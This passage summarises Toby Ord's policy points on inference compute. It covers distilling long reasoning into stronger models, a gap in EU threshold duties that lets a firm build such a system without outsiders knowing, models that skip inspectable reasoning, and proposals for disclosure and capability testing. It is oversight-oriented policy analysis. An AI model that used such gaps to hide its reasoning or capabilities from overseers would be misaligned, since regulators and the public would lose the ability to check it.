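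Developers can also use the extra computation during training. They could have a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process, as AlphaGo Zero's designers did with search. Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models in general. If it did, a company could build a much stronger system without outsiders knowing, because the EU threshold's duties apply only once a model goes on the European market. The new model might also answer without the long reasoning that people could have inspected. Ord therefore recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

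He also suggests that regulators rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. Regulators can test programming skill in days, but testing ten-year strategy directly would take ten years. They could instead test the abilities that planning depends on, such as predicting how people will respond to a new policy, and repeat those tests as computation gets cheaper.
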